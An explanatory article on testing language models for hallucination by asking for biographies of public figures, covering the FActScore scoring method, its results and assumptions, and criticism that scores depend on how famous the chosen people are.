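# Biographies of public figures as a test for hallucination in language models, and the limits of that test

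## How a language model is tested by asking about a person

A language model is a computer program that writes text one word or part of a word at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Their text is usually fluent whether or not it is true, and researchers use the word hallucination for a false or baseless statement that a model presents as fact. To measure how often this happens, researchers need questions whose answers they can check, and many researchers ask about people. They give the model a biography prompt, such as "Tell me a bio of Albert Einstein", or a short question about someone's birthday or university, and compare the answer with Wikipedia or another reference.

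### How a model stores facts

A language model learns facts in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which software adjusts the model's parameters (often billions of numbers) until the model predicts the next word well across a huge body of text. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) tested how well a model can answer questions from its parameters alone. They trained T5, a Google model with up to 11 billion parameters, to answer trivia and search-engine questions without the accompanying documents, and the largest versions competed with systems that looked the answers up. They called the task closed-book question answering, after exams taken without the textbook, because the model can use only what it learned in training, without search or supplied documents. They noted as a drawback that such a model "hallucinates realistic-looking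 answers when it is unsure".

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and researchers have a rough picture of how these layers handle a question about a person. According to earlier work summarized by Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) in *How do language models learn facts?*, early layers combine the pieces of a name into one internal representation of the person, later layers add what the parameters hold about that person, and the last layers select the item the question calls for. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) complicate this picture in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They gave two models sentences such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", replaced the internal values at some layers with those for another person, such as Bill Gates, and checked whether the models still answered "German". For most facts,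 the answer needed several layers, often not adjacent ones, and a different set of layers could usually produce it too. Because researchers can't read a fact like Merkel's mother tongue from a single place in the model, the practical way to find out what a model holds about a person is to ask it.

A model can hold a fact and still fail to produce it when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when shown the article text leading up to it, and as known only if the model also answered four separate questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not produce 25–33% of them without working through intermediate reasoning first.

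### Why a fluent sentence can be false

During pretraining, a model learns to produce fluent language from text that isn't labeled true or false. Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so large models rarely get them wrong, but a person's birthday follows no pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares the problem to sorting photographs of pets by the pet's birthday, a task at which every algorithm would fail.

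*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind that article, reports trying this test on its lead author, Adam Kalai. The researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got a different wrong date each time. When they asked three popular models for the title of his dissertation, each gave a different wrong title. One of these, "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", is plausible for a computer science dissertation. A model could learn the usual form of such titles from thousands of other dissertations, but not the title of Kalai's.

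Their paper also puts this into mathematics. Mix true sentences with an equal number of random false ones, and use the probabilities that the model assigns to sort the mixture into true and false. Then, leaving out correction terms that are usually small,

error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × error rate of the sorting.

If a person's birthday is absent from the training text, a model can do little better than chance at telling the right date from the 364 wrong ones, because they all look equally plausible. A model that always gives a date will therefore nearly always be wrong about such birthdays.

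Zucchet and colleagues saw the same thing develop as they trained small models on biographies of invented people, each with a unique name and six facts: date of birth, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and place of residence. The models first learned general statistics, such as which universities occur and how often. Progress then stalled, for longer when there were more people, and the models started to link particular facts to particular names only after the stall. At that point they also began to give confident wrong facts about people absent from the training data, though with less confidence than for people in it. The models had 44 million parameters and were trained on template sentences, so the exact timing may not carry over to a commercial chatbot.

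Developers train chatbots further, partly to make them admit ignorance. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default, and an internal signal for a familiar name switches that default off. Claude answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about the unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers turned the signal on by hand, the model replied that Batkin plays chess. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had earlier found similar signals and could use them to make a model invent facts or refuse to answer. The signal also misfires without intervention, when the model recognizes a name but lacks facts about the person. If that is common, a model may be more likely to invent details in a biography of a slightly known person than in one of a completely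 unknown person.

### False, unsupported, or contrary to a document

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word from machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence, to summarization, where it meant anything the source document did not support, even if it was true. For chatbots, which often have no source document, it came to mean content that is wrong about the world.

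Three faults are easy to confuse. A false statement does not match the facts. An unsupported statement has no backing in the text that the researcher checks against, though it may be true. A statement can also be true but contradict a document that the user supplied. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a model that correctly dates the founding of Google to 1998 when the supplied text says 2001. This third fault cannot arise in a closed-book biography, because the user supplies no document, but it is still difficult to tell false statements from unsupported ones.

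In *HalluLens*, however, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) classify an error that a model repeats from its training text as a factual mistake, not a hallucination, because the output agrees with what the model learned. This distinction is reasonable for a developer looking for the source of a fault, but it does not matter to a reader misled by the biography. It also affects test scores, since the choice of definition "directly shapes what a benchmark measures" (*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, 2026).

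### One biography, checked statement by statement

Take an invented botanist, Maren Tolvik, and suppose that Wikipedia has an article about her. A researcher enters "Tell me a bio of Maren Tolvik", and the model produces this:

"Maren Tolvik was a botanist, born in Bergen in 1931. She studied at the University of Copenhagen, wrote a guide to the plants of Svalbard and played the cello."

*FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the scoring method. An evaluator splits the answer into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks each one against a reference text called the knowledge source, here the person's Wikipedia article. A statement counts as supported if the knowledge source backs it. Doing this by hand is slow, so most studies use a checker, an automatic system that both splits the answer and judges the statements.

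| Atomic fact | Wikipedia article | Verdict | In reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolvik was a botanist | Agrees | Supported | True |
| Her birthplace was Bergen | Agrees | Supported | True |
| Her birth year was 1931 | Agrees | Supported | True |
| She studied at the University of Copenhagen | Gives Oslo | Unsupported | False |
| She wrote a guide to the plants of Svalbard | Agrees | Supported | True |
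| She played the cello | No mention | Unsupported | True |

Factual precision is the share of a model's statements that are supported, here four out of six, or 67%. The statements about the cello and Copenhagen lower the score equally because both are unsupported, although only one of them is wrong. A study repeats this for many people and averages the scores.

Factual recall is the share of expected facts that an answer includes. If ten facts in the article belong in a short biography and the answer covers four of them, recall is 40%. This measure is awkward to use because somebody has to decide what a biography should include. Bang and colleagues avoid that decision by setting a fixed target of 32 supported statements. Tolvik's biography scores 12.5% against that target, mostly because it is short.

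A model can raise its precision without raising its recall by writing less. If the same answer left out the university and the cello, its precision would be 100% and its recall would still be 40%. At the extreme, the model abstains by declining to answer or replying that it does not know who Tolvik is. There is then nothing to check, and Min and colleagues leave such replies out of the average. The wording of the prompt can also lead a model to write less. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) still uses "Tell me a bio of", but also instructs the model to omit any detail it is uncertain about and to put one fact in each sentence. Precision scores from that prompt are therefore hard to compare with scores from the bare request.

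The other common test asks short questions such as "Where did Maren Tolvik study?" This question has one right answer, Oslo, and a grader marks each reply as correct, wrong or an abstention. OpenAI's PersonQA is a set of such questions about public figures. The grader doesn't have to split replies into separate claims, and every model is tested on the same facts, whereas a model writing a biography can choose which facts to include and avoid those it is likely to get wrong. But short questions don't show which false details a model adds without being asked.

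Either test needs a list of people, and researchers must decide how well known those people should be. They usually estimate popularity, meaning how much people write or read about someone, from Wikipedia page views or the number of mentions in training text. Bang and colleagues, who draw their questions from Wikipedia pages of all kinds, estimate how often a page's content appears in training data from how central the page is in a network of links.

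### Where the biography test came from

Wikipedia biographies were a standard dataset for text generation years before chatbots. In *Neural Text Generation from Structured Data with Application to the Biography Domain*, Lebret, Grangier and Auli (2016) released WikiBio, a collection of 728,321 English Wikipedia biographies, each with its infobox, the table of basic facts on the page. The task was to write the biography's opening sentence from the table, and systems sometimes invented facts. The infobox of Frederick Parker-Rhodes, a linguist and plant pathologist among other things, did not directly state an occupation. A simple baseline system called him an English cricketer, one version of the neural model called him an Australian rules footballer, and only the fullest version produced "computer scientist". Lebret and colleagues noted that their training method penalized a wrong nationality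 no more than a wrong article or pronoun, and they called for a way to evaluate factual accuracy beyond the usual scores, which count overlapping words. *Learning to generate one-sentence biographies from Wikidata* (2017) followed with more than 400,000 pairs of fact records and texts, and *Generating Full Length Wikipedia Biographies* (2022) extended the task to whole articles, written from material retrieved from the web. All of these systems were given facts to write from, whereas a closed-book prompt asks a model to write a biography without supplying any.

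### What the score is supposed to show

Researchers disagree about what a biography score shows. Some consider it a sound test of how much a model invents. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they consist of specific statements that are not matters of opinion, because their subjects vary widely in nationality, profession and fame, and because Wikipedia covers them reasonably well. Critics reply that the score mostly reflects which people the researcher picked, so the same model can look reliable on a list of film stars and unreliable on a list of minor botanists. Others accept the scores but object that biographies test only knowledge of separate facts about individuals, and that a model that does well on those may still make mistakes when it explains a drug or summarizes a contract.

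Much of the disagreement is about three questions, one of which is what causes the errors. If models make up facts mainly because the training text contains little about a person, the score will depend mostly on how well known the chosen people are. If models fail to recall facts they learned, or guess when they could decline to answer, the same weakness should appear on other subjects, and biographies are a better guide to a model's general behaviour than the critics accept.

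The checking may also be unreliable. The claim about Tolvik's cello was true, but it counted against the model because Wikipedia didn't mention it. This may happen more often with obscure people, since their articles tend to be short. If so, some claims about them that look invented would be true but missing from Wikipedia.

The test also has to specify how to count refusals. A model that declines to write about obscure people keeps its precision high by writing only about famous ones, and it can score higher than a model that attempts every biography and gets most of them right.

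## The case for biographies as a test of factual accuracy

Min and colleagues, whose scoring method is called FActScore, still give the fullest argument that biographies make a sound test. They argued that biographies contain specific claims, cover many kinds of people and have a good reference text in Wikipedia. Much of what people ask chatbots for is harder to score. An account of why a war began, for example, mixes facts with judgments, and two historians could disagree about whether a given sentence in it is right.

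The variety of people also lets a researcher make the test easier or harder without changing its form, by asking about heads of state or about footballers who played only a few professional matches. A test on the chemical elements would not offer this range, because there are only 118 of them and all have long Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia seldom contradicts itself, so a researcher can use it as the only reference for the whole list.

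Biography prompts also produce many statements to check with little writing by the researcher. Each short question has to be written separately and yields a single judgment, whereas a biography prompt can be reused by changing only the name. The systems that Min and colleagues tested wrote between 26 and 41 separate statements per biography, so a list of 183 names produced more than 5,000 statements from ChatGPT alone. That is a lot of evidence from a short list, though less than 5,000 independent statements would provide, because a model that confuses a person with a namesake will get many statements in the same biography wrong.

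Min and colleagues also objected that many earlier scoring methods judged whole sentences. The average sentence in ChatGPT's biographies contained 4.4 pieces of information, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. A grader who fails any sentence containing an error would give zero both to an answer that is two-thirds right and to one that is nine-tenths wrong. A more lenient grader needs a category such as "partly supported", and graders disagree about where it begins. Splitting each sentence into its pieces of information and grading them separately avoids both problems.

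### How the researchers chose 183 people

Min and colleagues selected people from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, who also had a Wikipedia article. They sorted these people by nationality and fame. Their measure of fame was the larger of two numbers, how often Wikipedia's text mentions the person and how many views the person's page receives, because each was sometimes too low, for instance when software failed to connect a mention with the right person. They used this number to divide people into five bands, from "very rare" (below 100) to "very frequent" (100,000 or more).

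The researchers defined nationality by country of citizenship and grouped countries into four regions: North America; Europe and the Middle East; Asia and the Pacific; and Latin America and Africa. They drew about nine people from each of the 20 combinations of the five bands and four regions.

Min and colleagues' list tests models evenly across levels of fame. A purely random draw would have produced mostly names few readers recognize, because most people with a Wikipedia article are obscure. A list based on what users actually ask would probably lean toward celebrities. The even draw is reasonable for comparing models, but because it represents neither population, the average score does not estimate how often a chatbot user will meet an error.

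### From a paragraph to a percentage

The researchers gave each system only a request for a biography and used a set of rules to find and remove refusals. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, then broke each remaining answer into atomic facts. Human annotators corrected the result, splitting the model's atomic facts further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%.

A second group of annotators, freelancers with fact-checking experience who had passed a two-hour qualification test, labeled each statement. They marked a statement Irrelevant if it had nothing to do with the person or depended on an earlier statement that had failed. Otherwise they checked it against English Wikipedia and marked it Supported or Not-supported.

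One sentence from their data shows how this works. Asked about the singer Ylona Garcia, a system listed three television programs in which she had supposedly appeared. The sentence yielded eight statements:

| Statement | Label |
|---|---|
| Garcia has been on several television programs | Supported |
| She took part in *ASAP* | Supported |
| The letters *ASAP* are short for *All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party* | Supported |
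| *ASAP* is a television program | Supported |
| She took part in *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* | Not-supported |
| That program is a TV show | Irrelevant |
| She took part in *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | Not-supported |
| That program is a TV show | Irrelevant |

If this sentence were the whole answer, its factual precision would be 4 ÷ 8, or 50%. Writing f(y) for the factual precision of an answer y, Min and colleagues define a model's score as

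FActScore = average of f(y) over all the prompts that the model answers.

Suppose the same model also writes 30 statements about a second person, 27 of them supported, and declines to write about a third. Its score is the average of 50% and 90%, which is 70%, and the third person is not counted. Pooling all 38 statements would instead give 31 out of 38, or 82%. The formula gives each biography equal weight, so a very long and accurate account of a president counts no more than a bad account of an obscure singer.

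Min and colleagues list three assumptions behind the formula. The first is that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a statement. They tested this by giving a tenth of the answers to two annotators, who agreed on 96% of labels for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI, a service that combines a language model with a search engine. Around a fifth of the disagreements were mistakes by an annotator. About 70% came from statements that were open to argument, such as whether Gerhard Fischer was an inventor. His Wikipedia article has "inventor" in its title, but according to the text, Alexander Graham Bell had invented a metal detector decades before Fischer patented his. Another was whether the actor Chadwick Boseman was a producer, since he produced one music video. With agreement around 90%, such cases can't account for much of a gap of 13 or 16 points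 between two systems.

The second assumption, that every statement matters equally, is harder to defend. The fact that *ASAP* is a TV show counts as much as the fact that Garcia appeared in it, and a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as an invented criminal record. The formula also does not measure factual recall. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate but incomplete answer about Mary I of England, which describes how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and came to the throne.

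The third assumption is that pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. Wikipedia mostly meets this condition, but its pages disagreed about whether the Australian politician Tim Fischer became ambassador to the Holy See in 2008 or 2009. An annotator could therefore mark either year as supported or unsupported, depending on which page they checked.

### What the human annotators found

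The results date from early 2023, and all three systems are long obsolete. The results still matter because they made the test well known.

| System | Web search | Prompts answered | Atomic facts per answer | Supported | Not-supported | Irrelevant | Abstained | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | No | 99.5% | 26.3 | 42.3% | 43.2% | 14.0% | 0.5% | 42.5% |
| ChatGPT | No | 85.8% | 34.7 | 50.0% | 27.5% | 8.3% | 14.2% | 58.3% |
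| PerplexityAI | Yes | 90.7% | 40.8 | 64.9% | 11.1% | 14.8% | 9.3% | 71.5% |

In each row, the three labels and the abstentions add up to 100%, apart from rounding. ChatGPT's score is its 50.0% of supported statements divided by the 85.8% of prompts it answered. The denominator therefore includes Irrelevant statements, although the instructions describe them as material to remove from the biography. Without them, InstructGPT would score about 49%, ChatGPT about 65% and PerplexityAI about 85%. The order would stay the same, but PerplexityAI's lead over ChatGPT would grow from 13 points to 21.

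PerplexityAI is affected most because it often copied search results about somebody else. An answer about one John Estes, for example, described the television actor William Estes. In the other two systems, irrelevant statements nearly always depended on an earlier error, as with Garcia's TV programs. About a quarter of PerplexityAI's answers contained material about the wrong subject, compared with roughly 1% for the others. It is debatable whether this counts as hallucination, since the statements about William Estes may be true, but they still misinform a reader who wanted to know about John Estes.

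PerplexityAI's result was surprising because it could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page. Min and colleagues examined 30 of its unsupported statements and found that Wikipedia directly contradicted 13. One dated the fighter Glover Teixeira's American citizenship to November 2023 instead of November 2020. Another called the pitcher Eric Hacker player of the year instead of player of the week. Seven more were absent from pages that should have mentioned them if they were true, such as a film missing from an actress's list of films. Five were opinions, often copied from a journalist whom Wikipedia quotes, and three were annotators' errors. Wikipedia therefore directly contradicted fewer than half of the "unsupported" statements. The sample is small and covers only a search-based system, but it is a reason not to treat 100 minus the score as the percentage of statements that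 are false.

PerplexityAI also attached citations to some of its sentences. Citations appeared in 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported ones, so having a citation did not indicate that a sentence was accurate.

Precision fell steeply as the people became more obscure. In all three systems, statements near the end of a biography were also considerably less accurate than those at the start. Min and colleagues suggest two causes. First, a biography usually opens with nationality and profession, which appear in training text more often than later details do. Second, a model builds on what it has already written, so an early mistake can produce further ones. The data do not distinguish between these explanations, but the second would be a strong argument for asking for whole biographies, because answers to short questions end before one error can lead to another.

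Checking one answer by hand cost about $4, at hourly wages of $15 to $25. At that rate, checking the 549 answers to the 183 prompts would cost about $2,200, which a developer could afford once but not after every adjustment to a model.

### The automatic version

Min and colleagues therefore built an automatic checker. InstructGPT splits the answer into statements, a search program finds the five most relevant passages in the person's Wikipedia article for each one, and a second language model uses them to label the statement true or false. In one variant, the statement must also pass a check that estimates how likely its words are given the text of Wikipedia. When the researchers used the better of two variants for each system, the automatic score came within two points of the human score, but verdicts on individual statements were less reliable than that suggests.

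The researchers then ran the automated check on biographies of 500 more people, chosen in the same way as the first 183. For each person, twelve models either wrote a biography or declined, and the researchers added a human-written biography, for 6,500 items in total. Checking these by hand would have cost 26,000 dollars.

GPT-4 and ChatGPT had about the same precision, but GPT-4 declined less often (12% of prompts against 16%) and wrote more statements per answer (61 against 37). The precision score alone does not capture these differences. Both models did far better than those with publicly available parameters. Within a family, larger models were more accurate. Alpaca's precision, for example, rose with each increase in size from 7 billion to 13 billion to 65 billion parameters. But models of the same size also differed. Among those with 7 billion parameters, Alpaca and Vicuna reached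 about 40%, MPT-Chat 30% and StableLM only 17%. Vicuna also wrote about three times as many statements as Alpaca at nearly the same precision.

These results are good evidence for the test. A measure that ranked models at random, or that reflected only their willingness to write at length, would not have shown the advantage of larger models so consistently.

The comparison with human writers is weaker, because the human-written biographies were almost certain to score well. They came from DBpedia, which takes its content from Wikipedia, and the checker compared them against Wikipedia. Every model scored well below them. Min and colleagues, who call the task fairly easy, present this gap as a correction to claims that models were approaching human performance.

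A later replication supports the rankings. Fonseca Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, rebuilt the checker with freely available models because the original depended on commercial ones and on an early version of Meta's LLaMA that had become hard to obtain. They tested four models against the original human labels and chose Olmo to split the answers into statements and Gemma to judge them. They then rescored the stored biographies from ten of the models Min and colleagues had tested. The new scores correlated with the original ones at over 0.99, where 1 is the maximum, and the order of the models barely changed.

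The scores did change with the checker. GPT-4 scored 73% and 60% with the two original checkers and 50% with the new one, all for the same biographies. StableLM scored 17%, 16% and 9%. A researcher can therefore trust FActScore to distinguish a good model from a poor one if the same checker scored both. A single percentage is much less informative, and comparing percentages from two papers with different checkers is close to meaningless.

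Min and colleagues limit their results to factual precision in biographies of people, and suggest that others could apply the method to recent events, using news articles as the source, or to scientific findings, using the research literature. They claim only that biographies meet the method's assumptions well enough for the scores to be meaningful. Their evidence supports this claim, with the reservation about equal weights.

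### False statements about people do harm

Another reason to test models on people is that a wrong statement about a person can harm that person as well as mislead the reader. The person may never see the statement and has no easy way to correct it.

Courts and regulators have started to deal with such cases. In 2023 the American radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia, after a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit and the summary falsely named Walters as a defendant accused of misconduct. The journalist quickly worked out that the statement was false and did not publish it. The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings about errors, and that Walters had not shown fault by OpenAI or any damage.

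The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organizations to keep personal data accurate, whether or not an error damages anyone's reputation. The Austrian privacy group noyb relied on this rule in April 2024, when it complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. In March 2025 noyb filed a second complaint, in Norway, for a man with no public role. When he asked ChatGPT about himself, it falsely said he had committed a grave crime and included correct details about his home town and his children.

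These cases show why a developer should care about errors concerning people, but they support the biography test less than they seem to. The wrong birthday is the kind of error that FActScore counts. The false summary of a lawsuit came from a request about a document, and a closed-book biography prompt might never have produced it. The Norwegian would not have been a test subject, because Min and colleagues chose only people with Wikipedia articles, as most later studies do.

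People without an article probably have the most to lose from false claims. A reader can quickly check an odd claim about a senator, and a newspaper may already have done so, but there is often no source for checking a claim about a private person. The scoring method also fails in these cases, because without an article as the knowledge source, a checker would have to mark every statement as unsupported, including the true ones. For most private people, a model should say it does not know who they are, but the method gives no credit for that answer.

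A test aimed at this harm would need people who have agreed to take part and can check the answers about themselves. It would also need invented names, for which any confident biography is wrong, and it would need to weight errors by the harm they could cause. Under the present formula, a model that gives ten people the wrong birth year scores worse than a model that falsely accuses one of them of fraud.

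### Who still uses biography tests

OpenAI has largely stopped using biographical tests to measure hallucination. Its system cards, which describe each model's safety testing, reported PersonQA results into 2025, and the GPT-5 card from August 2025 included FActScore's biography prompts. The hallucination results in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) include neither test. OpenAI instead uses real ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details, in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It has the new model answer at the same point, then checks whether the reply contains any factual error and whether it repeats the one the user flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the series, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged ones significantly less often.

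OpenAI's August update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), adds two sets of prompts, one representative of ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts and the other made up of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A grading model with web access checks the answers for errors and measures both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of answers with at least one wrong claim. The updated Sol model's error rates were roughly 60% lower on all three sets than those of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced. The smaller Luna model's error rates were lower by a similar amount on the medical, legal and financial questions but by only about 30% on the other two sets.

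OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, returned to testing only on the flagged conversations, where Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from October, also list only this test under hallucinations.

The August update counts wrong claims within an answer, as Min and colleagues did with FActScore, but it changes the subject matter and the reference text. It checks claims against the web instead of a single Wikipedia article, so a true detail that Wikipedia omits need no longer count against the model. Its prompts also come from what people really ask, which a list of 183 names can't provide.

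Anyone can download the FActScore names and prompts and repeat the experiment on a rival's model, but outsiders cannot rerun OpenAI's test because its conversations are private. Unlike a fixed list of people, the flagged conversations also favor new models. Each was included because an older model got it wrong, so a new model that was equally accurate overall but made different mistakes would score better on them. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use, but that warning doesn't address the bias toward new models. GPT-6 Astra's improvement over its predecessor is encouraging, but a biography test of both models would have been a useful additional check on whether it invents less.

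Researchers outside the companies have kept using biographies, partly because the names, the prompts and a set of human labels are free. To test a method for reducing hallucination, they need a task on which models still make many mistakes and someone can label each one. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, from June 2026, uses 682 people from the FActScore data to test a method meant to keep the risk of false claims below a limit the user sets in advance. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, wrote 20 biographies of each person, and GPT-4o rated its confidence in every claim. GPT-5.4 then labeled the claims using the person's Wikipedia article. According to those labels, the method kept the risk below the limit.

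The same paper compares an older method, which deletes doubtful claims from a finished answer, with a new one, which picks among complete answers that pass a confidence threshold and falls back on refusal. On biographies, the older method scored higher when refusals counted, because the model that graded usefulness rated a trimmed biography above none, although the answers the new method did give were fuller. On 500 mathematics problems, the new method had a clear advantage, since deleting doubtful steps often left a solution that never reached its answer. Statements in a biography are simple to count, and can be deleted without making the rest unusable, because they don't depend on each other as the steps of a proof do.

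## The case that the score depends on which people are chosen

Critics object that a biography score mostly reflects which people the researcher picked. This objection is serious only if models are much more accurate about some people than about others, and researchers use lists that differ in how many of each they contain. There is good evidence for both conditions.

### How the mix of names changes an average

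Suppose that a model gets 90% of its statements right about famous people, 60% about moderately known people and 20% about obscure people. One researcher tests it on a list that is 70% famous, 20% moderately known and 10% obscure:

0.7 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.1 × 20 = 77%.

Another researcher uses a list that is 20% famous, 30% moderately known and 50% obscure:

0.2 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 46%.

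Both tests used the same model, but a reader who sees only the two percentages could easily take them for the scores of a good model and a poor one.

This would be tolerable if a harder list lowered every model's score equally, since most researchers use the scores to compare models. But a change of list can also reverse a ranking:

| | Famous people | Obscure people | List with 80% famous | List with 50% famous |
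|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 95% | 20% | 80.0% | 57.5% |
| Model Y | 88% | 40% | 78.4% | 64.0% |

Model X is 7 points better than model Y on famous people and 20 points worse on obscure ones, so they tie when famous people make up 20/27 of the list, or about 74%. X does better overall only when the share of famous people is higher than that.

If both models write about everyone on the list, changing the mix of famous and obscure people can reverse their ranking only if X is better on one group and Y is better on the other.

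### How much fame mattered in early tests

In the best-known measurement, by Min and colleagues, ChatGPT's factual precision fell from about 80% for the most famous of five bands of people to 16% for the most obscure. A researcher could have given the same model almost any score between 16% and 80% by varying the mix of names from those two bands. The published score of 58.3% depended on drawing evenly from all five.

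Web search reduced the effect of fame but did not remove it. PerplexityAI, which uses a search engine, lost half of its precision between the top and bottom bands, while ChatGPT lost four-fifths. PerplexityAI's loss was 64% when Min and colleagues scored whole sentences instead of separate statements.

That was unexpected, because two earlier studies had found that models with access to retrieved documents answered short questions about as accurately for rare subjects as for common ones. A single retrieved page may well contain the one fact a short question needs, but a biography needs dozens. A search for an obscure person can also return pages about a better-known namesake, as happened with John Estes.

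Both of those studies found that rarity strongly affected accuracy when models answered without retrieval. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer of a trivia question. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

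*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), by Mallen, Asai and colleagues, introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 short questions generated from Wikidata. Models answered more accurately about popular subjects, with popularity measured by Wikipedia page views. Larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on those subjects.

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) followed with *Head-to-Tail*, which has 18,000 questions about subjects grouped by popularity into head (most popular), torso and tail (least popular). They tested 16 models, and accuracy generally fell from head to torso to tail.

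All of these results come from models that are now obsolete, and the three question sets cover films, books and places as well as people. But the results do show that the effect of fame isn't limited to biographies, so a researcher who replaced biographies with short questions would still have to decide how many obscure subjects to include.

### What newer models do

Newer models still do worse on obscure subjects in some tests, though the pattern is less regular. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) asked models for long descriptions of rivers, natural disasters and cars. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored between 74% and 88% on the most popular subjects and between 50% and 63% on the least popular. ChatGPT's score fell much more steeply in 2023, but that test was about people, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

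Giordano and Razniewski (2026) report a different pattern in *Beyond Questions*. They asked models to list everything they knew about a subject as short statements, then checked these against Wikipedia and up to 20 web pages. In one experiment, they grouped subjects of all kinds by the number of statements on their Wikidata pages and drew 200 from each group. The table gives factual precision.

| Model | Fewer than 20 Wikidata statements | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |
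|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69.0% | 64.2% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.4% | 42.8% | 48.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 46.4% | 43.0% | 43.4% |

Only DeepSeek shows the familiar pattern. GPT-5.4 was more precise about the least popular subjects than about the most popular. The prompt probably explains much of this. Its instructions were to return an empty list for a subject the model didn't recognize, and it suggested 5 or 10 facts for a little-known subject but 50 to 100 or more for a very popular one. A model following these instructions gives only its most certain facts about a minor figure but has to include less certain ones about a major figure. Precision alone would suggest that GPT-5.4 performs worse on popular subjects, but its factual recall rose with popularity, from 34% in the lower two groups to 47% in the top one.

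The choice of subjects may also have reduced the differences in the results. Giordano and Razniewski kept only subjects with a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters and at least ten Wikidata statements. This rule excludes many of the people a model is most likely to invent things about.

The table also contains a real case of the reversal between models X and Y. Llama 4 Scout is 9 points ahead of DeepSeek on the least popular subjects and almost 5 points behind on the most popular. The least popular, middle and most popular groups make up 62%, 33% and 5% of the benchmark, and with those weights Llama 4 Scout wins by 45.1% to 39.7%. If the weights were 10%, 20% and 70%, DeepSeek would win by 45.9% to 43.6%. Each figure in the table comes from a sample of 500 statements, so DeepSeek's lead in the top group could be chance, but Llama 4 Scout's lead in the bottom group is less likely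 to be. Llama 4 Scout also covered only about 9% of the reference facts, against at least 35% for DeepSeek, and few users would prefer it for its precision.

*LLMpedia* (2026) had three models choose their own subjects and write encyclopedia articles about them. It compared 1,000 subjects that all three had covered with 1,000 from each model's own collection. Wikipedia supported 88.6% of GPT-5-mini's statements on the shared subjects and 78.6% on those from its own collection. The figures were 85.8% and 77.6% for DeepSeek, and 79.1% and 64.5% for Llama-70B. Each model thus scored between 8 and 15 points lower on its own list, and GPT-5-mini's lead over Llama-70B grew from under 10 points to 14. The shared subjects were probably better known, since three models had chosen them independently.

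But a falling score doesn't always mean more false statements. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a related project, checked about 20,000 statements and found that the share it could confirm fell from 94% to 56% as the articles moved further, link by link, from the starting subject. The share it found false stayed below 2%, and nearly all of the change was in statements it could neither confirm nor refute. FActScore would count all of those against the model, so some of ChatGPT's fall from 80% to 16% may also have come from Wikipedia articles too short to confirm what it wrote.

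### The lists that researchers use

Researchers who test models on biographies have no standard list of people. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (Liu and Wu, 2024) uses 8,541 names from Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches, in order to cover people whom users might plausibly ask about. Some of them appear only in the Wikipedia article that accompanies a search. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tests a statistical method on Gemini 2.5 Pro's biographies of 524 computer scientists. That list is adequate for testing the method, but the model's accuracy on it does not establish its accuracy for people in general.

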